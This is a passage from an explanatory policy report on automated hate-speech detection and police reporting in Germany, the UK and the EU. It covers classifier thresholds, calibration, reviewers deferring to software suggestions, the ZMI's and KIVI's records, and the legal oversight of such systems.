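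Berlin registered 3,505 proceedings under section 86a in 2024, up from 1,759 in 2020. The ministry links a marked rise to the conflict in Gaza after 7 October 2023. PEN Berlin partly blames an overly strict reading of the law for the national figures on speech offences. Both explanations may be right, and the totals don't show how many of the posts were lawful.

In one insult case, the journalist Rainer Meyer had tweeted that Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, would not stand out in a group of "train-station alcoholics". Habeck signed a criminal complaint in April 2023, and an appeal court acquitted Meyer thirteen months later because the remark was a protected opinion, according to Brussels Signal's *German police raid man's home over tweet mocking Greens politician* (2024).

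Software appears to have played a part when YouTube blocked a music video by the German singer Heino within minutes. The song, "Erika", was popular in Hitler's army, but its words are harmless. For that reason, Wolf (2026), in *Das Problem heißt Erika*, considers the block probably unlawful, and criticises moderation that is arbitrary and at least partly automated. Heino called the block the work of "thought police", an accusation that Wolf rejects. In the Bolz case, by contrast, the words themselves were forbidden and the dispute was about how the author used them. The Heino case also led to a blocked video rather than a police visit.

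### Harry Miller and non-crime hate incidents

British police could record lawful speech as a non-crime hate incident, meaning an event that broke no criminal law but that somebody perceived as motivated by hostility towards a protected group.

Harry Miller, a former police officer, posted 31 tweets about transgender issues between November 2018 and January 2019. A member of the public, rather than an automated system, reported them to Humberside Police. The force recorded a non-crime hate incident, and an officer went to Miller's workplace and then spoke to him by phone. Miller came away thinking that further tweets could lead to prosecution, although the police accepted that the existing ones weren't criminal.

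In February 2020 the High Court ruled that the police had interfered disproportionately with Miller's freedom of expression. In December 2021 the Court of Appeal went further and found the national guidance on recording such incidents unlawful. It was concerned that people would hold back from expressing lawful opinions if they knew the police might record them. Police could also, in principle, disclose the record in an enhanced background check for certain jobs.

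The College of Policing's later guidance, *Responding to non-crime hate incidents*, was narrower. It allowed police to record an incident without the personal data of the person complained about, and set out when they could include that data, such as when there was a real risk of significant harm or of a future crime. But according to the UK government's *Government response to non-crime hate incidents final report*, forces applied the rules inconsistently, and officers continued to visit people over insults and routine arguments.

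The system is now being phased out in England and Wales. In January 2026, Lord Herbert, who initiated a review by the College of Policing and police chiefs, said in *Non-Crime Hate Incidents should be abolished* that the main proposal was for police to stop using their crime systems for incidents that aren't crimes. The final review appeared on 31 March, and the College of Policing promised in *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) that lawful free speech "is not a police matter". The government accepted the recommendations and committed to implementing them fully by the end of 2026, according to Jones's *Letter from the Minister of State for Policing and Crime* (2026).

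Police will still record some incidents below the criminal threshold, but only where there is a clear risk of harm. They won't automatically delete existing entries, according to GB News' *Non-crime hate incidents officially scrapped as police told to catch criminals*. The opposition's home affairs spokesperson dismissed the change as a rebrand. The effect will depend on how officers interpret "risk of harm". The old rule would have been especially unsuitable for automatic detection, because most of what a hate speech classifier flags is lawful and somebody could perceive hostility in nearly all of it.

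### Do people write less when they feel watched?

The Court of Appeal inferred a chilling effect. PEN Berlin also claims that merely opening an investigation intimidates people, but gives no data. When asked twice whether such cases discourage journalists, the Berlin ministry replied that prosecutors must follow the law regardless of the impressions this creates, and it doesn't evaluate how searches affect free expression.

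The best-known measurements come from the United States. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the leaks. Visits to these articles, which were legal to read, fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. Comparison articles on other subjects did not show the same drop.

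Those visits could have fallen partly because terrorism was less in the news. An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, avoids that problem. In 2016, she reminded some of 255 American internet users that the government monitors what people do online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mattered mainly for people who accepted surveillance as necessary, and they became less willing to speak when they thought that most others disagreed with them.

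Participants said what they would do, on one topic, minutes after a reminder. Neither study concerns police who investigate public posts, and reading Wikipedia is less likely to attract attention than posting under a real name. The 20% to 30% figure can't be applied to German or British social media. No study seems to measure how lawful posting changes after a case like Bolz's.

The evidence on sanctions also doesn't distinguish deterrence from self-censorship. The four people whom Stahel and Weingartner interviewed may now be posting fewer insults, fewer lawful opinions or both. The fall in toxicity after Germany's deletion law is just as ambiguous, because Perspective doesn't measure whether a missing tweet was a crime. A study of self-censorship would need to count lawful posts on sensitive subjects, separately for the groups that hate speech targets.

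### Reports of child abuse images

For a system in which software sends the police reports in very large numbers, the best-documented example is the detection of child abuse images. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports through NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them, and found 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law. (The government's count under Article 18 of the DSA gives a slightly higher total, 207,453.)

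The software may have found exactly what its operator wanted in some of the other 99,375 cases. An American company reports what American law requires, and German law differs in places. For example, German law exempts certain private pictures that teenagers make by consent, which a company would still have to report. A report can also contain too little information for anyone to assess it, even if the software worked as intended.

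Software can correctly identify what a picture shows and still flag an innocent person. In 2022, the New York Times described the case of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted a doctor to see them before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police obtained his search history, location data, messages and photographs from Google before concluding that there had been no crime. Google closed his account and refused to restore it even after the police cleared him, so he lost years of emails and family photographs.

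Every irrelevant report also takes time from other cases. If a BKA employee needed ten minutes for each of the 99,375 reports, that would take about 16,600 hours, a year's work for ten people. In February 2026 The Guardian reported that child abuse investigators in the United States were complaining about "junk" tips from Meta. Meta defended its cooperation with law enforcement. Both sides could be right, because a company can answer police requests quickly and still send many tips that lead nowhere. American companies can also be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse images, but not for reporting too much.

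Only the workload in this comparison also applies to hate speech, where it could become much worse. The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 9,971 of a million posts. At ten minutes each, checking those alone would take one investigator about a year. Lower Saxony's unit has nine investigators, and a million posts is a tiny part of what people write in a day.

The 52%, on the other hand, is almost no guide to how accurate hate speech reports would be, because matching a post with known examples doesn't establish a crime as it can with abuse images. "Deutschland erwache!" would be easy to put on a list, but searching for it would turn up posts by neo-Nazis, historians, Bolz and Fleischhauer alike. The people who receive hate speech reports therefore have to interpret far more of them, and may still disagree after reading them in full.

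## Can thresholds and human review keep wrong reports down?

A high threshold and a careful reviewer both reduce wrong reports, but each also lets more criminal posts through. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong report is compared with a missed post, which is a value judgment. How well review works in practice is hard to measure. Staff at Germany's ZMI judged 87% of the reports they processed to be criminally relevant, but the office never learns which of these led to a charge or a conviction.

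### The cost rule

A post has some probability p of meeting the standard. If the operator reports it, the report is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_wrong. If the operator leaves it alone, the expected cost is p · C_missed. Reporting is the better choice when

p · C_missed > (1 − p) · C_wrong

which is the same as

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applies the same rule to taking down comments. The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong report is relative to a miss. If a wrong report is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a wrong report, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the operator accepts up to nine wrong reports to catch one more threat.

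By the same rule, a threshold of t implies that a wrong report is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.5 means the two are equally bad, and 0.9 means a wrong report is nine times as bad. An operator who keeps a supplier's default threshold accepts the ratio it implies, perhaps without noticing.

Yadav calls the right threshold a contested value judgment and tries several ratios, all of which treat a missed comment as worse than a wrong removal. For reports to the police, many people would argue the opposite, at least where the suspected crime is an insult or a banned slogan. The people harmed by errors, such as someone the police visit after a wrong report or a family whose house is attacked after a missed threat, don't choose the threshold. That is a good reason for a public authority to set and publish the ratio, rather than leave it to whoever configures the software.

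An operator may need different thresholds for different uses. The threshold for removing a post can be lower than the threshold for reporting it to the police, because a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, while a wrong report may lead to a police search that can't be undone. Someone who only wants statistics needs no threshold, because accurate probabilities can be added up. Ten posts with a probability of 0.3 each count as three hateful posts, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5.

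The reporting centre REspect! sends a post to the BKA first and asks the platform to remove it only after the authorities' legal check has confirmed the suspicion, according to REspect! im Netz's *Kennzahlen 2025* (2026). This gives the police time to save the evidence, but the post stays up longer.

Flags from a typical classifier fall short of both thresholds. In the earlier example of a million posts, 19% of the flags for hate speech were right, far below the 80% threshold. Only 2% of the flags for violent hate speech were right, below even the 10% threshold. A missed threat would have to be about 50 times as bad as a wrong report to justify sending all the violent hate speech flags to the police unread.

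### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and many aren't. In a calibrated system, for example, about 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 meet the standard.

Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 online comments that several people had each rated as toxic or not. When the model gave ordinary comments a score of 0.97, which an operator would read as near certainty, on average only 49% of the raters had called them toxic. Across all scores on ordinary comments, the average gap between the model's probability and the share of raters who called a comment toxic was 33 percentage points. Correcting the scores with the raters' answers reduced the gap to 13 points.

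Larger models tend to do better. On a small set of 56 comments, the average gap ranged from about 5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol to 19 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The cheap model's average gap was 16 points, smaller than that of two of the 14 larger models.

Some operators ask an LLM how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. Wang and Song found that this would work for some models but not others. For DeepSeek and GLM, a low stated confidence was a good sign of a mistake. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 90% of the time. For MiniMax, however, 84% of the mistakes came with a confidence of at least 0.9, so a reviewer who read only the answers below that level would have missed them. Confidence thresholds also wouldn't have closed the gap in detecting attacks on women, because the models were about as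 confident in those mistakes as in others.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly calibrated on the texts that matter most. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of older open models as moderators, found that the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B differed from its accuracy by an average of only 3 points on harmful texts. On harmless texts the gap was 73 points, because the model confidently flagged many of them. Nearly everything in a real stream is harmless, so an operator would mostly encounter the larger gap. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest overall gap but missed more harmful texts than any other model in the comparison.

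The same score can also mean different things for different groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that any single threshold is then biased. For example, a score of 0.85 might mean an 85% chance of hate speech for most posts but only a 50% chance for posts written in African American English. With a threshold of 0.8, the operator would report both kinds of post, and at this score half of the reports on posts in African American English would be wrong, compared with 15% of the others. To avoid this, the operator would have to calibrate the scores separately for each group, which requires enough labelled posts from each.

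Calibration also goes out of date when the base rate changes, as the Perspective example showed. It requires a decision about what the probability refers to. Yadav uses the share of raters who object to a comment, and points out that a value of 0.5 then reflects a divided public rather than a 50% chance of an error. A reporting centre might want the probability that a prosecutor would open a case, or that a court would convict. Calibrating scores against either requires collecting the outcomes of real cases.

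### Which posts should a person read?

Software can also leave the decision to a person. Yadav adds this option at a fixed cost, C_review, and treats the person's decision as final. Reading a post is then worthwhile if it costs less than the risk of either automatic decision:

C_review < p · C_missed  and  C_review < (1 − p) · C_wrong

If an operator considers a wrong report four times as bad as a miss, and reading a post a tenth as bad as a miss, people should read every post whose probability of being criminal is between 0.1 and 0.975. Software could hardly ever be 97.5% sure that a post is criminal, so this operator should report almost nothing that a person hasn't read.

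For threats, a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong report. If having a person read a post is a tenth as bad as a wrong report, people should read posts with a probability of being a threat between about 0.011 and 0.9, and posts above 0.9 should go to the police unread. Flags for violent hate speech that are right only 2% of the time are therefore worth reading, but not worth reporting unread.

These rules send reviewers the posts where an automatic mistake would do serious harm, which aren't necessarily the posts that people disagree about. In Yadav's test, the model's confidence was no better than chance at picking out the comments that divided the raters most. One sarcastic comment that called women a "sub-species" scored 0.96, but only 40% of the raters considered it toxic. An operator who sends reviewers only the posts with middling scores will leave much of the satire and coded language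 to the software.

The model also classified each comment in six narrower ways, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and Yadav found that comments with several uncertain classifications tended to be the divisive ones. This is only a partial remedy. It identified divisive comments well in the main collection but barely better than chance among 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech, so an operator monitoring for hate speech can't rely on it.

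Reviewers also make mistakes. The next table continues the example of a million posts, on the assumption that each reviewer approves 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones.

| | Right reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2,320 | 9,971 | 19% |
| After one reviewer | 2,088 | 997 | 68% |
| After two independent reviewers | 1,879 | 100 | 95% |

One fairly good reviewer removes 90% of the wrong reports, but precision is still below the required 80%. A second reviewer raises it well above 80%. The two reviews together lower recall from 80% to 65%, because each reviewer also rejects some posts that meet the standard.

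The gain depends on reviewers judging the posts for themselves. If the one reviewer accepted the software's decision on half the flags and judged only the rest, 5,484 wrong reports would remain and precision would fall from 68% to 29%.

### Do reviewers defer to a machine's suggestion?

The closest experiment to this situation is in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 450 people living in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to report the illegal posts under the right provision of criminal law. The illegal posts involved Nazi symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or drug sales.

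A third of the participants had an AI assistant that suggested one provision and gave a reason. Another third saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no help. For each person with help, the assistant was right about one of the illegal posts and, by design, wrong about the other. The table shows how often people chose the right provision.

| Type of help | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
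|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When participants saw a single wrong suggestion, more than half chose the wrong provision. Plausible mistakes misled them most, such as suggesting the offence of publicly inciting crimes (section 111) for a post that fell under section 130. Participants who saw arguments on both sides resisted these mistakes much better, even though the researchers had made the arguments for the wrong provision more persuasive.

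The protection makes decisions slower. When the assistant was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. The single suggestion also seems to have produced slightly more right answers in those cases, though the difference could be chance. Taking the percentages at face value, a single suggestion gives better results overall only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. In the German competition on insults, even the best systems were probably right on only 70% of the tweets they flagged.

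The participants were online workers, not police officers or lawyers. The researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the experiment shows how people choose between offences but not whether they would clear a lawful post that software had flagged. Seeing arguments on both sides didn't make people more restrained either. When the assistant wrongly suggested an overly broad offence, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could again be due to chance.

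Professionals defer to software as well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which experts checked automated decisions less carefully than they would have checked their own. Police officers followed an algorithm's wrong advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm and they were free to ignore its advice. People also overrode correct advice. Adding a reviewer can therefore introduce new errors, and requiring one by law doesn't guarantee a careful check.

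Still, deferring to software can help when it is more accurate than the people using it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking cases in which a court can rule against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. But the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement. Hate speech flags in an ordinary stream of posts are mostly wrong, so a reviewer who follows them risks making many more errors.

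How an AI's work is presented to reviewers affects their accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI's fact-checking of difficult claims. When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence it had found, without the verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people instead saw the model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model was right but did not clearly improve when it was wrong.

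A reporting centre could apply this by showing reviewers the post, the surrounding conversation and the legal definition, and hiding the software's score until they have decided. Reviewers would still know that the software had flagged every post in the queue. Mixing in some unflagged posts would help, because reviewers could no longer assume that any given post had been flagged.

Heavy workloads probably make reviewers defer more to automated advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased reliance on such advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, also cites evidence that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Neither paper gives an hourly number of posts above which review stops working. The simulated moderators in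 the Twitter audit read 100 posts an hour, one every 36 seconds. Participants in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues took more than three minutes per decision, although they also had to complete a reporting form.

The threshold and human review can't be set separately. Lowering the threshold to catch more threats gives the same staff more flags to read in the same time, and some of the extra wrong flags may get through because nobody checked them properly.

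No published experiment seems to have tested how well staff at a reporting centre or a police hate crime unit judge flagged content when most of the flags are wrong. The best available evidence on how such offices perform is what they publish about their own decisions.

### The ZMI's record

The ZMI reviews reports without AI. In August 2025, the German government answered "No" to a parliamentary question about whether the ZMI used AI to process them (Bundesregierung, *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen im Umfeld der Zentralen Meldestelle*, 2025). The ZMI doesn't appear to have announced any use of AI since then. The media authorities do send it some of the cases they find with KIVI, an AI tool.

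From January 2024 to June 2025, the ZMI received 36,015 reports.

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hessen gegen Hetze | 16,864 |
| REspect! | 13,875 |
| State media authorities | 3,665 |
| Prosecutors' offices in Munich and Hesse | 396 |
| Others, including companies' reports under the DSA | 1,215 |

About 96% came from the two reporting centres and the media authorities. In the same period, ZMI staff judged 30,873 reports criminally relevant and 4,745 not relevant, so 87% of the reports they decided on were relevant. (A few hundred reports were still waiting for a decision or had come in shortly before the period.)

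The share is high largely because somebody has already filtered the posts. REspect!, for example, passed on only 21% of the posts it received in 2025 and 35% in 2024, according to REspect! im Netz. By contrast, only about half of the largely automated reports of child abuse images from 2024 were criminally relevant, and the BKA forwarded cases from them to state authorities only 16,000 times, according to heise's *Sexual abuse*.

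The ZMI's relevance rate fell from 94% in the first quarter of 2024 to 81% in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to 84% in the second. The government doesn't explain why the rate has fallen since 2024. The centres may have become less selective, the posts may have become harder to judge, or ZMI staff may have become stricter. The ZMI now records the relevance rate separately for each partner and gives the partners monthly feedback on its legal assessments, but the government's answer doesn't include the rates for each partner.

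A relevance rate of 87% reflects only a first legal opinion, not the share of authors convicted. The ZMI still has to find out where the author probably lives, and it found a likely location in Germany for about 74% of the relevant cases it had finished processing. At these rates, about 64 of every 100 reports reach a local authority in Germany. A prosecutor may then close the case, or a court may acquit, but the report still counts as relevant. An example is Norbert Bolz's post about "Germany awakens", which the ZMI passed to Berlin and which counts as relevant however the case ends.

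The government's answer includes a second figure of 87% that is easy to confuse with the first. It is the share of relevant cases in which the ZMI found either a responsible German authority (74%) or a possible location abroad (13%). The government uses this rate to judge the ZMI's success, but an office would score well on it even if many of the posts it sent to the right police forces were lawful.

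The ZMI can't use a better measure, because it receives no information about investigations, charges or verdicts. The government cites data minimisation, the principle that authorities should not collect more personal data than they need. But a monthly count of charges, convictions and closed cases for each offence would not need to include names. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a post that the ZMI calls relevant has an 80% or a 30% chance of being a crime, or calibrate software on the ZMI's decisions with confidence.

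Many of these reports don't concern hate speech. The ZMI assigned 20,425 of them to a German authority and an offence. About 41% fell under section 86a, on banned symbols, and 30% under section 188, on insulting or defaming politicians. Only 17% fell under section 130, on incitement to hatred.

Overwork is probably not the ZMI's main problem. It had about 70 full-time positions filled in July 2025 and received roughly 95 reports per working day, fewer than two per person. The government declined to give an average caseload because staff tasks vary widely, but it said nobody had filed a notice of overload since the start of 2024. If the ZMI had received the 250,000 reports a year that officials once expected, the same staff would have had about 14 per person per working day.

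Reports to the ZMI have since dropped from 11,427 in the first half of 2025 to 4,962 in the same period of 2026, according to the news agency dts (2026), which cites the newspaper Welt and another government answer. Hesse has turned its nationwide reporting centre into an advice service for people affected in Hesse. Without the 6,424 reports from that centre, the total for the first half of 2025 would have been 5,003, so this change alone could explain nearly the whole drop. The 57% fall is therefore weak evidence of how many criminal posts there are online.

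A case from another part of the BKA shows what can happen when a check is missing. In June 2026, *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reported that the BKA had accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one apparently a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. Meister describes the notices as automated and writes that the police had evidently not checked the videos. The BKA admitted the mistake only after the journalist asked about it.

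### Finding the posts that the system missed

As the example of KIVI showed, staff who read only the flagged posts don't see the ones the software missed. They may not notice that the software fails to recognise a new code word.

The ZMI has a similar gap in what it knows about the reports it rejects. Since 2021, prosecutors in Hesse have sent back 73 cases because they disagreed with the ZMI about whether a post was criminally relevant, but none between January 2024 and June 2025, according to the Bundesregierung. That would be an excellent result if the prosecutors had reread all 4,745 rejected reports, but the government didn't say in its answer how many they reread, and they may not have reread any.

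The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged posts. If a share b of the unflagged posts meets the standard, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include none that do is (1 − b)ⁿ, which is about 5% when b is 3/n. Someone who reads 3,000 unflagged posts and finds none that meet the standard can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Even if only 0.1% of unflagged posts are hateful, the software may be missing a large share of the hateful posts. In the example of a million posts, it leaves 987,709 unflagged, and 0.1% of those is 988 posts. Since it found 2,320 hateful posts, missing 988 would mean a recall of only 70%. It actually missed 580, and with that many misses, a sample of 3,000 unflagged posts would still contain no hateful ones about one time in six.

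For threats, a sample of this size is almost useless. The software found 200 violent posts. Even if staff read 3,000 unflagged posts and found no violent ones, the software could still have missed up to about 990, so its recall could be anywhere between 17% and 100%. To show that it had missed no more than 50, staff would have to read about 59,000 unflagged posts without finding a single violent one. At 100 posts an hour, that would take one person nearly 600 hours.

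An operator finds missed hate speech faster by sampling more heavily from posts that score just below the threshold. Yadav built a test collection in a similar way, choosing about 119,000 comments to include many disputed ones and drawing about 25,000 at random. Only the random part gives an unbiased estimate of how common a type of post is in the whole stream, unless the operator weights each group by its true size.

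For example, staff might read 500 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts and find ten hateful ones, which suggests about 400 in that group. If they also read 2,500 of the remaining posts and find none, the remainder could still contain up to about 1,160 hateful posts. The first group supplies useful examples for retraining the software, but most of the uncertainty comes from the second, where hateful posts are rare and reading is slow.

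Whoever reads the sample should not know which posts the software flagged. A reviewer who knows that a post had a low score may defer to the score and judge the post acceptable, just as others defer to a high score. The software would then seem to miss fewer posts than it does.

A sample can only contain posts that the software scanned. If a group moves to a channel that KIVI doesn't scan, its posts will be in neither the flagged nor the unflagged sample, and the regulator will probably learn about them only when somebody complains.

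## Who oversees these systems?

Data protection authorities, courts, parliaments and regulators each oversee part of the process between scanning a post and opening a police file, but none of them seems to measure how often lawful posts reach the police. EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, but has much less effect on software that picks out posts for a person to read. Germany's media authorities have used KIVI for years under their general powers, and the states have drafted a specific law for it that is due to take effect in August 2027.

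### What each overseer can see and stop

A data protection authority can inspect a system, including its secret parts, and order a media regulator or reporting centre to stop processing personal data unlawfully. It checks whether the operator is allowed to use the data, but not normally whether a flagged post was a crime. Its powers over the police are narrower. Germany's federal commissioner can order the BKA to correct a breach only if the breach is serious and the commissioner has already objected formally.

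Courts can stop these systems, but only if someone brings a case, and people can't sue over a report they don't know about. Germany's reporting duty failed because Google and Meta had the money and the motive to challenge it. In 2023 the German constitutional court struck down Hamburg's rules on automated analysis of police data and made Hesse rewrite similar ones. The court reasoned that the more a program can reveal about people who have given no cause for suspicion, the stricter the legal conditions must be. That principle probably applies to social media too, although the rules in question concerned police databases. In an ordinary case, a judge deciding on a search warrant sees the post and the prosecutor's file, but not how many similar posts the software flagged wrongly.

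Parliaments can ask questions about these systems, and much of what the public knows about KIVI and the ZMI comes from answers to questions from the AfD. But Berlin's government had to ask the media authority before it could answer questions about KIVI. German media authorities are independent of the government so that ministers can't use them to control the media. For the same reason, a minister can't order one to publish its error rates, and a parliament would have to change the law to require it.

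Germany's Federal Network Agency approves the country's trusted flaggers and can withdraw their status. That status affects how platforms treat their notices, but according to the German government, the ZMI handles reports from trusted flaggers like any others.

Outside auditors mostly examine companies. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and platforms must include indicators of their moderation software's accuracy in their transparency reports. Public bodies that scan posts for crimes have no comparable duties.

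### When software decides alone

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets the data protection rules for police and prosecutors. Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law, but it must at least give people the right to have a human intervene. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination over characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion. Media authorities and reporting centres generally come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which contains a similar rule on automated decisions.

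A flag that a person reviews is not a decision in this sense. A system that sends reports to prosecutors without anyone reading them first, as Croatia's may do, is harder to classify. Its operator could argue that the prosecutor makes the decision and the software only supplies information.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. Schufa said it only calculated scores and banks decided who got a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an unread report might count as a decision if prosecutors opened a case on nearly every report they received. This is an open question because the judgment interpreted the GDPR, not the police directive.

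The directive doesn't specify how carefully a reviewer must read. Someone who approves a flag every few seconds has formally made a human decision.

### The passenger-data judgment

The Court of Justice described adequate human review in more detail in a case about air travel, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines give passenger data to a national unit, which checks them against police databases and set criteria for suspicious travel. A person must review every match before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

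The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people picked out by the automated checks turned out on review to be wrong matches. That is a precision of 17% at most, close to the 19% in the earlier example of a million posts. Such a high error rate didn't make the system unlawful, but it made the human review essential. The court required the following:

- Reviewers need clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is right, and must check that it isn't discriminatory.
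- The unit has to keep records that allow others to check the review.
- Authorities must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's.
- The software may not use machine learning that changes the assessment criteria without human control.
- If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The person concerned must be able to do so too, unless state security is at stake.

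Self-changing criteria were banned because, if nobody can explain why a program produced a match, a reviewer can't check it properly and the person concerned can't challenge it effectively.

The judgment applies directly only to passenger data. An opaque program does less harm in hate speech detection because a reviewer can read the post and judge it without knowing why the software flagged it, while a passenger's booking may contain nothing that confirms or dispels the suspicion. But reading individual posts doesn't show whether the software flags some groups or political camps more often than others. Somebody has to examine the program and the posts it didn't flag to find that out.

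### Is police detection of hate speech high-risk under the AI Act?

Software that only labels posts is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act lists the police uses that count as high-risk, and hate speech detection isn't among them. The listed uses are assessing who may become a victim of crime, using lie detectors, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing who may offend, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

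Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate a person. A classifier that scores the sentence "Burn down that house" evaluates a text. If the police add up the scores of each account's posts and rank the account holders by how dangerous they seem, the system evaluates people and should count as high-risk. A system that also gives an LLM the author's earlier posts, follower count and self-description is somewhere in between. Adding such context could make detection more accurate but also bring the system under stricter rules.

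The police list probably doesn't cover KIVI, even if KIVI profiles people, because media authorities aren't police. But the list also includes systems used on behalf of the police, so it might cover KIVI if a police force commissioned the searches.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to the uses on this list from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties include accuracy testing, logs and effective human oversight. The Act's ban on predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime has applied since February 2025.

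Germans also disagree about who should supervise these police systems. The AI Act in principle gives the job to data protection authorities. A German government bill would instead create a chamber at the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. Sombetzki (2026) argues in a statement to the Bundestag that the Act's choice of data protection authorities reflects a need for independence and expertise. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) that an earlier draft would massively weaken fundamental rights. Lawmakers were still discussing the bill in August 2026.

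### What KIVI's operators can account for

The media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg has used KIVI since 2022. In January 2026 it answered 23 questions from an AfD member of Berlin's parliament. The replies are in Senat von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026).

The questions included how many of KIVI's hits staff had confirmed each year and how many cases they had forwarded each year to the police or the ZMI. The authority replied that it keeps no such statistics. It might still have overall totals, but it gave none. Bavaria's BLM uses the same tool and published figures of 51 and 60 forwarded hate cases for 2025, so it is possible to count them.

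KIVI searches partly with keyword lists, which the media authorities keep secret so that people can't adapt their content to avoid detection. That risk justifies keeping the lists from the public, but not from a court or an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

When KIVI finds suspicious content on a page, it also searches the pages linked from it, according to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). It might therefore search a news article only because an extremist channel linked to the article to attack it. In Berlin and Brandenburg, outside complaints also add sites to the search, so the people who complain partly determine whom KIVI monitors.

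The authority checked data protection itself, in a "self-audit" that it says meets the GDPR's requirements for an impact assessment. The GDPR makes the operator responsible for that assessment, so the authority didn't break a rule by doing its own. An impact assessment considers the risks to people's data and rights, but it needn't measure how many flags are wrong, and the authority mentioned no outside audit that did. People whose posts KIVI processes can learn about the processing from a general notice on the authority's website.

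KIVI also relies partly on a private company. It analyses its results on Amazon servers in Dublin and uses Amazon's Rekognition service for images, according to Thüringer Staatskanzlei's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026). Thuringia's government confirmed that the outside services process sensitive data such as political opinions and that running KIVI involves transferring personal data outside the EU. It considers the transfers lawful under the current data agreement between the EU and the United States and standard contract clauses. The agreement covers privacy but not accuracy, and KIVI's error rate may change if Amazon changes its image model, as happened to users of Perspective.

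It is also unclear which other authorities receive KIVI's findings. The Berlin-Brandenburg authority says that no public bodies except the media authorities have access to the system. Thuringia's government lists law enforcement agencies among those that can have access to its media authority's data. Both statements can be true if the police receive individual cases but can't log in. According to a question in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's domestic intelligence service told the newspaper Welt that it is in regular and close contact with the state's media authority. That contact may or may not include sharing KIVI's findings.

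### The proposed section 109a

The states want to give KIVI its own legal basis because it affects an area that is sensitive for fundamental rights, according to their broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission der Länder, 2025). Until now, the media authorities have relied on their general power to supervise online media. The new section 109a of the State Media Treaty, an agreement between all 16 states, would allow automated searches of text, images, audio and video for possible violations.

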